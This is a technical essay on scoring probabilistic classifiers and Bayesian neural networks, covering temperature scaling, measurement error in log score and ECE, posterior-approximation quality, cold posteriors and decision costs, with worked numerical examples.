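Their theory also explains what happened to model A. Temperature scaling removes all the calibration loss for a linear classifier whose two classes are equally common and follow Gaussians of the same shape. The recalibration map also needs a constant if one class is more common, as in the three-model example, where the answer is "yes" 65% of the time.

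### Scaling an ensemble

Temperature scaling can be applied to an ensemble before or after averaging its members' probabilities, a choice that doesn't arise for a single network, and the order can change the ensemble's answer. Suppose three members give "yes" probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.01. Their average is 0.537, so the ensemble answers "yes". Scaling each member with a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 0.667, 0.667 and 0.091, which average 0.475, so the answer becomes "no". Scaling the average instead gives 0.518, and the answer stays "yes".

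Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the order made little difference in practice, as long as they used the whole ensemble's log loss to choose a single temperature. Fitting a separate temperature for each member worked less well. On CIFAR-10, it improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's, which would be expected if averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident.

They had clearer success with choosing when to stop training. When they stopped all the members once the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving, the ensemble had lower error and log loss than when each member stopped at its own best point. The members trained for longer and generally had worse log losses individually. Temperature scaling then brought no significant benefit, apparently because averaging had already offset the members' overconfidence.

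Joint tuning can also improve some scores and worsen others. On Covertype, a large tabular dataset about forests, tuning the weight decay for the whole ensemble lowered the error from 3.31% to 3.16% and the log loss from 0.084 to 0.083, but raised ECE from 0.001 to 0.004.

### Should a Bayesian network get credit for needing no validation data?

Comparing networks only after recalibration can hide an advantage of Bayesian methods. Temperature scaling needs labelled cases that the network hasn't trained on. If a Bayesian network is well calibrated without temperature scaling, it can train on those cases too. With a few hundred examples, the extra training data could matter more than a small difference in refinement.

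Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, tested Bayesian networks under such conditions. They used 20 public data sets, one with only 351 rows, and very small networks with two layers of four units. They compared the Bayesian networks with ordinary networks recalibrated by Platt scaling or one of two more flexible methods. The Bayesian networks were competitive on log loss, although the recalibrated networks used about 20% more data because of their calibration sets.

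However, the researchers in that study did use a validation set to decide how long to train the Bayesian networks. Ashukha's group likewise tuned the amount of noise in their Laplace approximation on held-out cases. The noise controls how widely the draws spread, and so how confident the averaged forecast is, which means that tuning it partly recalibrates the forecast, as tuning a temperature would.

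The usual reply is that a user can recalibrate anyway, often without giving up much training data. Guo and colleagues note that the temperature can be fitted on the same validation set used to choose a network's settings. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's experiments, setting aside 1% to 5% of the data mostly gave the best results. Setting aside less could make the temperature unstable, and setting aside much more weakened the networks by shrinking their training sets.

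The objection is strongest when labelled data are so scarce that even those few cases matter. A fair test would give both methods the same total number of labelled cases, split between training and validation in whatever way suits each method. The comparison by Borgohain and colleagues comes close to this, but it didn't allow the Bayesian networks to be trained on the cases used to calibrate the other models.

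### When the data change

Temperature scaling also relies on the validation data resembling the data the model will later be used on. Guo and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, and Ashukha's group tested only on such data. That group's finding that single networks can match some Bayesian methods may therefore not hold under distribution shift.

Models A and C show how an old temperature can mislead. Suppose that, after fitting, only inputs from the 0.4 group appear:

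| Temperature | Log loss of A | Log loss of C |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1.848 | **0.718** |
| Fitted before the change | **0.727** | 0.731 |
| Fitted after the change | **0.673** | 0.693 |

The old temperature still helps A, which was far too confident, but it makes C slightly worse than it is without scaling. On real data, an old temperature can also help or hurt, as in the earlier tests of language models on exam questions and circuit diagrams.

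Refitting the temperature requires labelled cases from the new source. In the example, refitting would bring A's log loss to 0.673, the best possible for this group. C's log loss could get no lower than 0.693, the loss from giving both answers a probability of 0.5, because no temperature can change C's answer from "yes" to "no".

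## Could the disagreement be measurement error?

Every published score is an estimate from a finite test set, so another test set from the same source would give slightly different figures, and perhaps a different winner. Some of the gaps in the benchmark comparisons are only a few thousandths of a nat or a few questions. We should therefore check that each ranking is more than noise before explaining why two scores rank the same models differently.

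### Comparing log scores case by case

The log score is an average over n test cases, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-case log probabilities divided by √n. On a large test set, the elpd lies within two standard errors of the log score about 95% of the time. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that one model has the higher elpd only if its interval lies entirely above the other model's.

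That rule is safe but wastes information, because it ignores the fact that both models were tested on the same cases. A surprising outcome usually lowers both log scores, and this shared part cancels when we subtract one from the other. For two models C and B, let $d_i$ be the difference in log probability on case i:

$$d_i = \log q_C(y_i \mid x_i) - \log q_B(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \text{SE}(\bar d) = \frac{\text{sd}(d_i)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

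The variance of $d_i$ is the sum of the variances of the two models' scores minus twice their covariance, so the standard error is smaller when the scores rise and fall together. Vehtari and colleagues recommend this paired standard error for comparing models.

Models B and C of the three-model example show how much it helps. This is what we would expect from 100 test cases:

| Quantity | Expected value | Standard error | Two standard errors either side |
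|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of B | −0.647 | 0.030 | −0.706 to −0.588 |
| Log score of C | −0.540 | 0.035 | −0.610 to −0.470 |
| C minus B | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.064 to 0.151 |

The two intervals overlap, but the paired difference is almost five standard errors from zero. It would take about 145 cases for the intervals to separate, but only about 17 for the paired difference to reach two standard errors.

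The paired standard error can never exceed the sum of the two separate ones. Intervals that don't overlap therefore establish a difference, but the models may still differ when the intervals overlap. Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from the two averages and their standard errors alone, because it depends on the covariance. They would need the published log probabilities for each case.

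Accuracy works the same way, and only the cases that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. Suppose one model beats another by five questions out of 500, which is roughly the deep ensemble's lead over BLoB on OpenBookQA. If the first model alone is right on 25 questions and the second alone on 20, the standard error of the lead is about √45, or 6.7 questions, which is larger than the lead.

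### How much can one case weigh?

If a model gives the true class a probability of $10^{-30}$ on one of 10,000 cases, that case adds 69 nats to the total loss and lowers the average log score by 0.0069 nats. A difference of that size could change the order of models in some published rankings.

The paired standard error gives some protection against reading too much into a lead that comes from one case. If two models give the true class the same probability in the other 9,999 cases, and the second gives it a probability near 1 in this one, the standard error of the difference is also 0.0069, so the lead is only one standard error.

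The log score and its standard error reflect a rare error only if the test set contains a case of it. An error that occurs on average once in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a test set of 10,000.

The differences on individual cases can show where a gap between two models comes from. Vehtari and colleagues compared two models that predicted whether households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their well water wanted to switch to a neighbor's well. The models differed by 16.4 nats in total, with a standard error of 4.4. A plot of the difference for each household showed that the gap came from one model's poor predictions for 10 to 15 households that had high arsenic levels but didn't want to switch. A difference that comes from a dozen cases can be real, but someone choosing a model would want to know which cases they are.

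### Estimating elpd without a test set

With little data, researchers may not be able to spare any for testing. Leave-one-out cross-validation instead predicts each observation from a model fitted to all the others, and adds up the log probabilities:

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation i. Computing the leave-one-out densities directly requires fitting the model n times, once without each observation. For a model of radon levels in 919 houses, fitting the full data took Vehtari and colleagues 93 seconds, and all the refits took more than 20 hours.

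Their shortcut, which took less than five seconds, reuses S draws from the posterior for the full data. The full posterior contains one factor too many, the probability of $y_i$, so each draw gets a weight of one divided by that probability. The estimate becomes a harmonic mean:

$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{p(y_i \mid w_s)}\right)^{-1}$$

If the observation has probability 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 under three draws, the plain average is 0.433 but the harmonic mean is 0.225, because the third draw gets 75% of the weight. With real posteriors, a few draws can get nearly all the weight, and the weights can have infinite variance.

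Vehtari and colleagues therefore smooth the largest weights by fitting a Pareto distribution to them. Its shape parameter, $\hat k$, measures how heavy the tail is. If $\hat k$ exceeds 0.7 for a few observations, they recommend refitting the model without each of them in turn. If it exceeds 0.7 for many, they recommend K-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into perhaps ten parts and refits the model with each part left out in turn.

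The paired standard error also applies to the leave-one-out terms, but it is less reliable there than on a separate test set. Each observation helps train the models that predict the others, so the terms aren't independent, and no estimator of their variance is unbiased in general. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) tests the standard error on simulated data, where the true difference in elpd can be calculated.

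Sivula and colleagues found that the estimated uncertainty in the difference between two models' log predictive densities was usually too small when there were few observations (fewer than about 100) or when the models made similar predictions. If a larger model's extra predictor has no effect, the distribution of the error can stay skewed however much data there is. Outliers that neither model allows for can also bias the estimated difference itself. Sivula and colleagues recommend checking and improving the models before comparing them. They add that when two models predict almost equally well, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

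In the radon example, adding soil uranium as a predictor improved the estimated elpd by 10.2, with a standard error of 5.1. The improvement is exactly two standard errors, so it would look weaker if the standard error were even slightly underestimated.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is hard to apply to neural networks. A network trained on 50,000 images would need 50,000 training runs. The shortcut, which reweights posterior draws instead of retraining, is least dependable for flexible models, because removing one observation can change their posterior considerably. *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (2022) traces this instability to the harmonic mean. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, give the 0.7 threshold for more than 2,000 draws, but many Bayesian networks average over only 10 to 100.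 Point-estimate networks and deep ensembles have no posterior draws to reweight. To compare all three kinds of model on equal terms, researchers need a held-out test set or K-fold cross-validation.

### ECE is rarely zero, even for a calibrated model

As in the example of the honest forecasters, sampling noise alone can give a calibrated model an ECE above zero. Suppose such a model has a confidence close to 0.8 on every case and is right 80% of the time. If 500 test cases are split equally into 15 bins, each bin holds about 33. The accuracy in a bin then has a standard deviation of 0.069 and differs from 0.8 by about 0.055 on average, so the model's ECE will be about 0.055 by chance.

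More generally, if $a_m$ is the true accuracy in bin m and $n_m$ the number of cases there, a calibrated model has an expected ECE of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m}\sqrt{n_m\, a_m(1-a_m)}$$

For a given accuracy, this is highest when the bins are equally full. The table assumes 500 cases and the same accuracy in every bin.

| Accuracy | How the cases fill the bins | ECE by chance |
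|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 equal bins | 0.055 |
| 80% | 400 cases in one bin, the rest spread over 14 | 0.04 |
| 80% | one bin | 0.014 |
| 95% | 15 equal bins | 0.030 |

The 80% model and the 95% model are both perfectly calibrated, but with 15 equal bins the more accurate model's ECE is 0.025 lower. Ashukha and colleagues warn that the bias of ECE can differ between models, and this is one way that can happen.

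Noise also makes real differences in ECE look smaller. If the 80% model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.10 in every bin, its measured ECE would average about 0.105, so noise would add only about 0.005. Noise adds more to a calibrated model's ECE, so the measured gap between the two models would be about 0.05, although the true gap is 0.10.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

Binning can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 on 95 answers, all correct, and nearly 1 on five answers, all wrong. If the two confidence levels fall in separate bins,

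$$\text{ECE} = 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0975$$

Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions, with confidence 0.95 on each right answer and 0.9999 on each wrong one. With 10 or 15 bins of equal width, all the answers fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is about 0.9525 and the accuracy is 0.95, so the ECE is about 0.0025. With 25 bins, the right and wrong answers fall in separate bins, and the ECE rises to about 0.097. The log score doesn't use bins, so this choice doesn't affect it, and the wrong answers alone add at least 0.46 nats to the average loss.

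Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower a model's calibration error. They recalibrated an image classifier and tested it on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (They used the root mean square of the gaps as their main measure, and found the same pattern with ECE.)

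Too few bins hide errors, and too many add noise. Plaud and colleagues report that an upper bound on the combined error is lowest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of cases. A test set eight times as large therefore justifies only about twice as many bins, though the result doesn't give an exact number for a particular test set.

### Do better estimators settle the ranking?

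A debiased estimator subtracts the part of each gap that noise would be expected to produce. This is simplest for squared gaps:

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

Suppose a bin holds 33 predictions with a confidence of 0.80, of which 25 are right. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0018, and the correction is 0.0057. The bin contributes a negative amount because the gap is smaller than noise alone would typically produce.

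Kumar and colleagues took this estimator from meteorology. They show that the number of cases it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number needed by the uncorrected estimator grows linearly. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) derives the same correction for the calibration loss of the Brier score.

Kumar and colleagues use simulation to estimate the bias in ECE's absolute gaps. They treat each bin's accuracy as a draw from a Gaussian centered on the observed value, recalculate the ECE many times, and subtract the average excess over the original value. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster numerical integral. Neither version recovers errors that cancel within a bin.

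A debiased estimate of calibration error isn't a test of whether a model is calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops such a test, found no clear relation between the debiased estimates and the test results on three image collections. The uncorrected estimator is a worse test because it rejects well-calibrated models too often, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that a modified debiased estimate, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution as the test set grows, so a confidence interval can be computed for the calibration error.

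Adaptive estimators set the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of cases. This avoids nearly empty bins, but the analyst still chooses the number of bins. Ashukha and colleagues tested an adaptive measure that covers every class and ignores probabilities below a threshold. Its ranking of ensembling methods on CIFAR-100 changed with both the threshold and the number of bins.

Smooth estimators replace the bins with a fitted curve of accuracy against confidence, or with a kernel that gives nearby forecasts more weight. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that estimates based on a fitted curve aren't guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower limit on the true error. Some other smooth measures are easy to estimate but measure a different quantity from the usual calibration error.

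*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) shows how much the choice of calibration error estimator can matter. It compared two methods of estimating how often a model's findings agree with reference labels at different hospitals. One method had the lower calibration error in 22 of 24 settings. That count fell to 18 with equally filled bins and to 21 with the debiased estimator. The same method did better overall each time, but up to four individual rankings depended on the estimator.

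None of these estimators is best for every purpose. A reasonable minimum is to report a debiased estimate for several numbers of bins, and to treat the ranking as unsettled if it changes with the number of bins. Proper scores such as log loss and the Brier score avoid this problem, because a fixed model's average score on independent test cases is an unbiased estimate of its expected score.

### Too few weight samples

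A Bayesian network has a further source of error, because the S weight settings it averages are a random sample from its approximate posterior. The average probability is unbiased, but its logarithm is biased downward by Jensen's inequality. Vehtari and Bockting give the approximate size of the bias for independent draws with moderate variation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat p\,] \approx \log p - \frac{\text{Var}(p_s)}{2\,S\,p^2}$$

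Here $p_s$ is the probability from one draw, $p$ the average over the whole posterior and $\hat p$ the average over S draws. Suppose two thirds of the posterior gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and the rest gives it 0.1. The bias is then about 0.016 nats with 10 draws and 0.0015 with 100. The draws disagree strongly in this example, and the bias is smaller when they agree.

More test cases don't remove this bias, because it has the same sign in every case. In one of Vehtari and Bockting's cross-validation experiments, small biases across 316 groups of data added up to about 5 nats. In another, a few observations were very unlikely under most draws and much more likely under a handful, and the total came out 78 nats too low, even with 4,000 draws for each refit.

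The bias is roughly proportional to 1/S, so doubling the number of draws halves it. If going from 10 draws to 20 raises the log score by 0.008, the score at 20 draws is still about 0.008 too low. Vehtari and Bockting advise against adding the predicted bias back, because the prediction adds noise and is poor when the bias is large. Ashukha and colleagues found that most popular ensembling methods need dozens of samples.

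If the aim is to judge the posterior approximation, a 10-draw log score is too low, and this measurement error biases a comparison with a point-estimate network against the Bayesian one. If the network will make its real predictions with 10 draws, the score measures the right thing.

The draws also cause random error that the paired standard error does not include. The same S networks usually predict every test case, so an unlucky draw affects many cases at once. Repeating the evaluation with fresh draws shows how large this error is.

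### Seeds and data splits

A paired standard error applies only to the two trained networks being compared. It can't show that one training method is better than another, because a new random seed would give different networks. Sivula and colleagues make a related distinction between comparing models fitted to one data set and comparing methods over all the data sets that might have arisen.

*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) includes both kinds of repetition in its tests of a method that samples weights around an already trained network. On CIFAR-100, the method gave a mean ECE of 0.013 across five separately trained networks, compared with 0.096 for the original networks and 0.028 after temperature scaling. On ImageNet, it lowered the ECE of a trained network in all ten evaluation splits but slightly worsened log loss and accuracy. Only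 the five networks capture variation from training. The ten splits show whether the result depends on which test images were used, but they aren't independent experiments because they reuse images from the same test set.

With several seeds, researchers can calculate the difference between two methods for each seed and then the standard error of the mean difference. This standard error is uncertain when there are few seeds, so with four, the mean difference must exceed about 3.2 standard errors, rather than about two, to be significant at the 5% level.

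### Deciding whether two rankings conflict

Two scores conflict over a pair of models if each score favors a different model by more than its measurement error. The following steps check this:

1. Test both models on the same cases, save every predicted probability, and choose the bins before looking at the results.
2. For the log score and accuracy, calculate the per-case differences and their standard error. Then remove the few largest differences and see whether the lead survives.
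3. For calibration, calculate a debiased error with several numbers of bins. To estimate the uncertainty of the difference, resample the test cases with replacement many times, using the same resampled cases for both models.
4. For a Bayesian network, double the number of weight samples and check that the log score barely changes.
5. If the claim is about training methods, repeat the comparison with new seeds and, where possible, new training data.
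6. If many methods are in the comparison, demand a larger lead. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so a few will probably differ by two standard errors through chance alone.

If only one of the two differences passes, then only one score has ranked the models and there is no conflict to explain.

The disagreement over models B and C is real, since B has the better ECE and C the better log score, but a small test set may not show it. With 100 cases, C's lead in log score is almost five standard errors, but B's lead in ECE is harder to detect. B's measured ECE averages about 0.04, although its true value is 0, and this reduces its expected lead over C to about 0.09. That lead has a standard error of about 0.05, so it would often be less than two standard errors. With 400 cases, B's lead in ECE would average more than four standard errors, so both differences would be clear.

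## Which score answers which question about a Bayesian network?

Suppose two scores rank a Bayesian network and a deep ensemble in opposite orders, and both leads are larger than their measurement error. More test data won't settle which model is better, because the scores measure different things. The answer depends on what the comparison is for. A researcher may want to check how well a method approximates the posterior, while a user may want good decisions or advice on which data to collect next.

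### Is the posterior well approximated?

Papers on approximate Bayesian methods often present a higher log score as evidence that a method is closer to the true posterior. Deshpande and colleagues show that a method can score higher without being closer, using linear models small enough that the approximations can be compared with the exact posterior.

In their first example, 100 points lie around a straight line, with noise that grows along the line. The model wrongly assumes a constant noise variance of 1. The researchers fitted a Gaussian approximation that almost matched the exact posterior, then stretched it step by step, which moved it away from the exact posterior but raised its log score on 10,000 test points. The exact posterior gives a 95% interval for the slope of [0.63, 1.07], while the best-scoring approximation gives [−0.29, 1.99]. Someone who chose the approximation by its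 log score could no longer conclude that the slope differs from zero.

The stretched posterior scores better only because it is far too uncertain about the slope, which makes up for the missing noise. The model assumes a noise variance of 1, but the true variance averages about 1.8. A prediction's variance is the assumed noise variance plus the uncertainty about the line. The exact posterior adds less than 0.03, while the widest approximation adds about 0.7, which brings the total close to the right value.

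In the second example, the model fits a straight line to 500 points that follow a curve. Deshpande's group approximated the posterior with SWAG, without artificially stretching it, using five learning rates from 0.001 to 10. The largest rate gave the highest log score and the worst approximation. Its interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], compared with [−1.96, −1.79] for the exact posterior. Here too, the extra width made up for noise that the model left out. The model assumes a noise variance of 0.5, but even the best straight line has a mean squared error of about 2.5.

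This can happen even when the model is correct. In the third example, the model is right about the line and the noise but has only ten data points. Two of the stretched approximations still scored higher than the exact posterior, by more than sampling error. Stretching further eventually lowered the score.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose outcomes have an unknown mean and a known variance of 1, and the exact posterior for the mean is a Gaussian with variance v. If its center is a distance e from the true mean, the elpd is

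$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\bigl(2\pi(1+v)\bigr)-\frac{1+e^2}{2(1+v)}$$

This is highest when v equals e². A wider approximation therefore scores better than the exact posterior when the center is more than one posterior standard deviation from the truth, and a narrower one scores better when it is closer. With a flat prior, the center is closer in 68% of data sets and further away in the rest, so some wrong approximation nearly always scores better than the exact posterior. Researchers usually have only one data set, and the exact posterior scores best only on average over many.

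### Three distances

Deshpande and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing three distances:

- from the approximation's predictions to the true process
- from the approximation's predictions to the exact posterior's predictions
- from the approximate posterior over weights to the exact posterior over weights

The log score estimates only the distance to the true process, up to a constant, not the distance to the exact posterior. If the exact posterior predicts badly, an approximation can be far from it and still be close to the true process.

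If the model is right and the training set grows without limit, the exact posterior's predictions normally approach the true process, so the two distances between predictions become nearly equal. Deshpande's group replies that nearly every real model is wrong in some way, and that there is little reason to use a Bayesian method if the data leave no uncertainty about the weights.

For neural networks, good agreement in predictions doesn't imply good agreement in weights. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions.

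The log score measures how close an approximate posterior is to the exact one when the exact posterior is the true distribution of the outcome. *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (2026) compares decoders for quantum error correction, where this condition holds. A decoder sees the results of some measurements and estimates the probability that a logical error has occurred. The exact posterior is the true probability of an error given those results, so the difference in expected log loss between two decoders equals the difference in their mean Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact posterior. The researchers could therefore compare decoders on problems too large for them to compute that posterior. The log score on test outcomes does not measure the quality of a posterior over network weights in this way, because nobody observes the true weights.

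### Bad models and bad inference

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, found the same problem in small neural networks. They fitted a curve to training data with a gap in the middle. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they treated as the exact posterior, was very uncertain in the gap. A faster approximation called probabilistic backpropagation gave the same average prediction with far less uncertainty. It had a higher log score (−0.25 versus −0.42) because the model was more flexible than the curve required and the average prediction happened to be good in the gap.

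On a second curve, where the model's flexibility suited the data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored −1.40 and probabilistic backpropagation −106.78. Probabilistic backpropagation therefore looked better than the exact posterior on the first curve but far worse on the second. Yao and colleagues conclude that predictive scores can't be used to tell a bad model from bad inference. They say the same of RMSE and coverage, so reporting those alongside the log score doesn't solve the problem. They suggest testing inference methods on synthetic data for which the exact posterior is known to predict well.

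A more direct test compares a method's predictions with those of a trusted reference. Izmailov and colleagues used their long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs as the reference. One of their measures, agreement, is the share of test images for which two methods rank the same class first. Another, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two methods' class probabilities, averaged over images. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on ordinary and corrupted images. The first row compares one chain of the reference with the other two.

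| Method | Accuracy | Total variation from reference | Accuracy, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 0.110 | **78.8%** | 0.214 |
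| Cyclical sampling with momentum | 89.6% | **0.099** | 76.4% | **0.194** |

On the corrupted images, Langevin sampling is the most accurate method, but cyclical sampling is closer to the reference. The reference is the least accurate, even though it is the best available version of the posterior, so accuracy on these images is a poor measure of how well a method approximates the posterior.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has limits as a reference too. Separate chains differ by 0.074 even on ordinary images, and no test can rule out that the method has missed part of the posterior. It also needs far too much computation for most networks.

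Another direct test uses an identity from variational inference. For an approximate posterior q(w),

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\bigr) = \log p(D) - \text{ELBO}(q)$$

Variational methods maximize the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, which is fairly easy to estimate. It is harder to estimate log p(D), the log of the average probability of the training data under the prior. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this estimate feasible by generating the data from the network's own prior, so that draws from the prior have a reasonable chance of fitting the data. In these tests, every method approximated the posterior less well as the assumed noise decreased.

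### Have researchers taken up the warning?

In their paper on microcanonical Langevin dynamics, Sommer and colleagues cite Deshpande's group and warn that a high LPPD doesn't necessarily mean a faithful posterior. They therefore consider it alongside other predictive and calibration scores. Together these scores describe the predictions more fully, but by Yao's argument they still can't show whether the posterior is faithful.

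*Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) also evaluates its samples from a Bayesian network's posterior by log loss on test data, because true posterior samples are unavailable. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) does the same.

Both papers also average the log losses of the individual weight settings instead of averaging the probabilities first. This leaves out the gain from averaging the probabilities, and it favors a sampler that finds one good network and stays there. In the earlier example, three settings gave the true answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so their log losses average 1.108. A sampler that never left the first setting would get 0.511, even if the posterior gave the third setting a third of its weight.

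### The dispute over cold posteriors

If the log score could measure posterior quality, the best posterior for prediction would always be the exact one. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian image and text classifiers predicted better with a "cold" posterior, which raises the posterior density to a power above one:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

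A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate it around its peaks. At T = 1, the Bayesian networks tested did worse than a single network trained in the usual way. Temperature scaling is a different method that changes the class probabilities without changing the weights.

In the simple Gaussian example, a slightly cold posterior would score better on 68% of data sets even though the model and the inference are correct. But the gain would be at most about 0.002 nats with ten observations and smaller with more observations, so a large cold posterior effect needs another explanation.

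The sampler may have caused the bad predictions. In *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, the statistician Yuling Yao pointed out that Wenzel's group had used Langevin dynamics without the usual correction for its errors and with limited checks that it had converged. The predictions might therefore not have come from the true posterior. But the post also describes a correctly specified regression with 100 observations and 20 predictors. In it, a variational approximation that was too narrow had a higher log predictive density than the exact posterior, averaged over many simulated data sets. Bayesian predictions are guaranteed to be the best on average only if the true coefficients also come from the prior. Otherwise, a more concentrated posterior can improve predictions in the same way as a better prior.

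Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in Wenzel's code. Augmentation gives the network more information than the posterior formula accounts for, so concentrating the posterior may be reasonable. With their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log score on film reviews, but ECE was slightly better at lower temperatures, so whether cooling helped depended on the score.

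In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) also attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and to the choice of likelihood in classification, not to a flaw in the posterior. But in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) cite a 2022 study by Nabarro and colleagues that found the effect can persist even when the Bayesian model accounts for augmentation properly.

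Cheng's group tested whether the inference method matters more than the prior. They trained image classifiers without augmentation on three data sets, with four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Changing the prior made little difference. Variational methods that treat the weights as independent showed a strong cold posterior effect, while results for the Laplace approximation varied. Methods that train several networks together and push them apart were more sensitive to temperature when they pushed apart the predictions rather than the weights.

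Cheng and colleagues didn't use augmentation, so it can't explain these results. The results, together with the absence of an effect under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, suggest that cooling often compensates for errors in the approximation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers ran only three seeds per setting and chose training settings by validation accuracy, which ignores most differences in confidence.

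A related method cools the likelihood but not the prior. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that this gives the exact posterior of the same model with noise variance Tσ². The likelihood depends on the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², so raising it to the power 1/T only replaces σ² with Tσ². The method therefore still follows Bayes' rule here, but with a different assumption about the noise.

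Someone who only wants good predictions can treat the posterior temperature as one more setting to choose on validation data, as Cheng and colleagues recommend. But a better log score at a low temperature isn't evidence that the cold posterior is closer to the true posterior.

### Will decisions be good?

A user who knows the loss from each kind of mistake can calculate the loss from acting on a model's forecasts. Suppose a clinic is deciding which patients to call back for a follow-up test. If an unnecessary test has a loss of 1 and a missed illness has a loss of 9, the clinic should call back anyone whose risk of illness is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

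Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have a 0.6 risk of illness, 300 have a risk of 0.2 and 600 have a risk of 0.02. Model V forecasts 0.6 for the 100 patients at highest risk and 0.08 for everyone else. Model W forecasts 0.02 for the 600 patients at lowest risk and 0.30 for the other 400. Both models are perfectly calibrated. The table shows the expected results, with the Brier score calculated from the probability of illness alone.

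| Quantity | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **88.8%** | 86.8% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | **0.090** | 0.096 |
| Log loss | 0.318 | **0.303** |
| Patients called back | 100 | 400 |
| Unnecessary tests | 40 | 280 |
| Missed illnesses | 72 | 12 |
| Total cost | 688 | **388** |

Model V is more accurate, but its total loss is 77% higher. It misses 60 ill patients whom W would have called back, and each missed patient counts as much as nine unnecessary tests. Accuracy ranks V first because it counts the two mistakes equally. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the clinic would call back only patients with a risk above 0.5, and V's loss would be 112 units against 132 for W.

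The two proper scores rank W and V differently because they give different weights to the possible thresholds. W has the lower cost at thresholds between 0.02 and 0.2, and V has the lower cost between 0.2 and 0.6. Log loss gives more weight to low thresholds, so it happens to rank the right model first here. A clinic that knows its costs doesn't need to rely on this coincidence, because it can score the models by total cost.

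If the costs are unknown, or differ among many users, a proper score gives a weighted average of the cost over the thresholds. A user who knows roughly what range the threshold falls in can do better by calculating each model's cost at several thresholds in that range. If W has the lower cost at each one, the user doesn't need to know the exact costs to choose it.

The same principle applies to continuous outcomes. Deshpande and colleagues advise choosing a score that measures errors in the quantity of interest. Squared error suits someone who needs only the mean. The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses the forecast's mean and variance, so it suits someone who needs both but not the rest of the distribution.

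### When should a model abstain?

Some systems can refer difficult cases to a person. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, answering with confidence p has an expected loss of 1 − p. The model should therefore refer a case when its confidence is below 1 − c. We can again compare models directly by their total loss from wrong answers and referrals.

Researchers often use a different measure, the AUROC for error detection, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing it between models, because each model makes different mistakes and the detection problem therefore differs from model to model.

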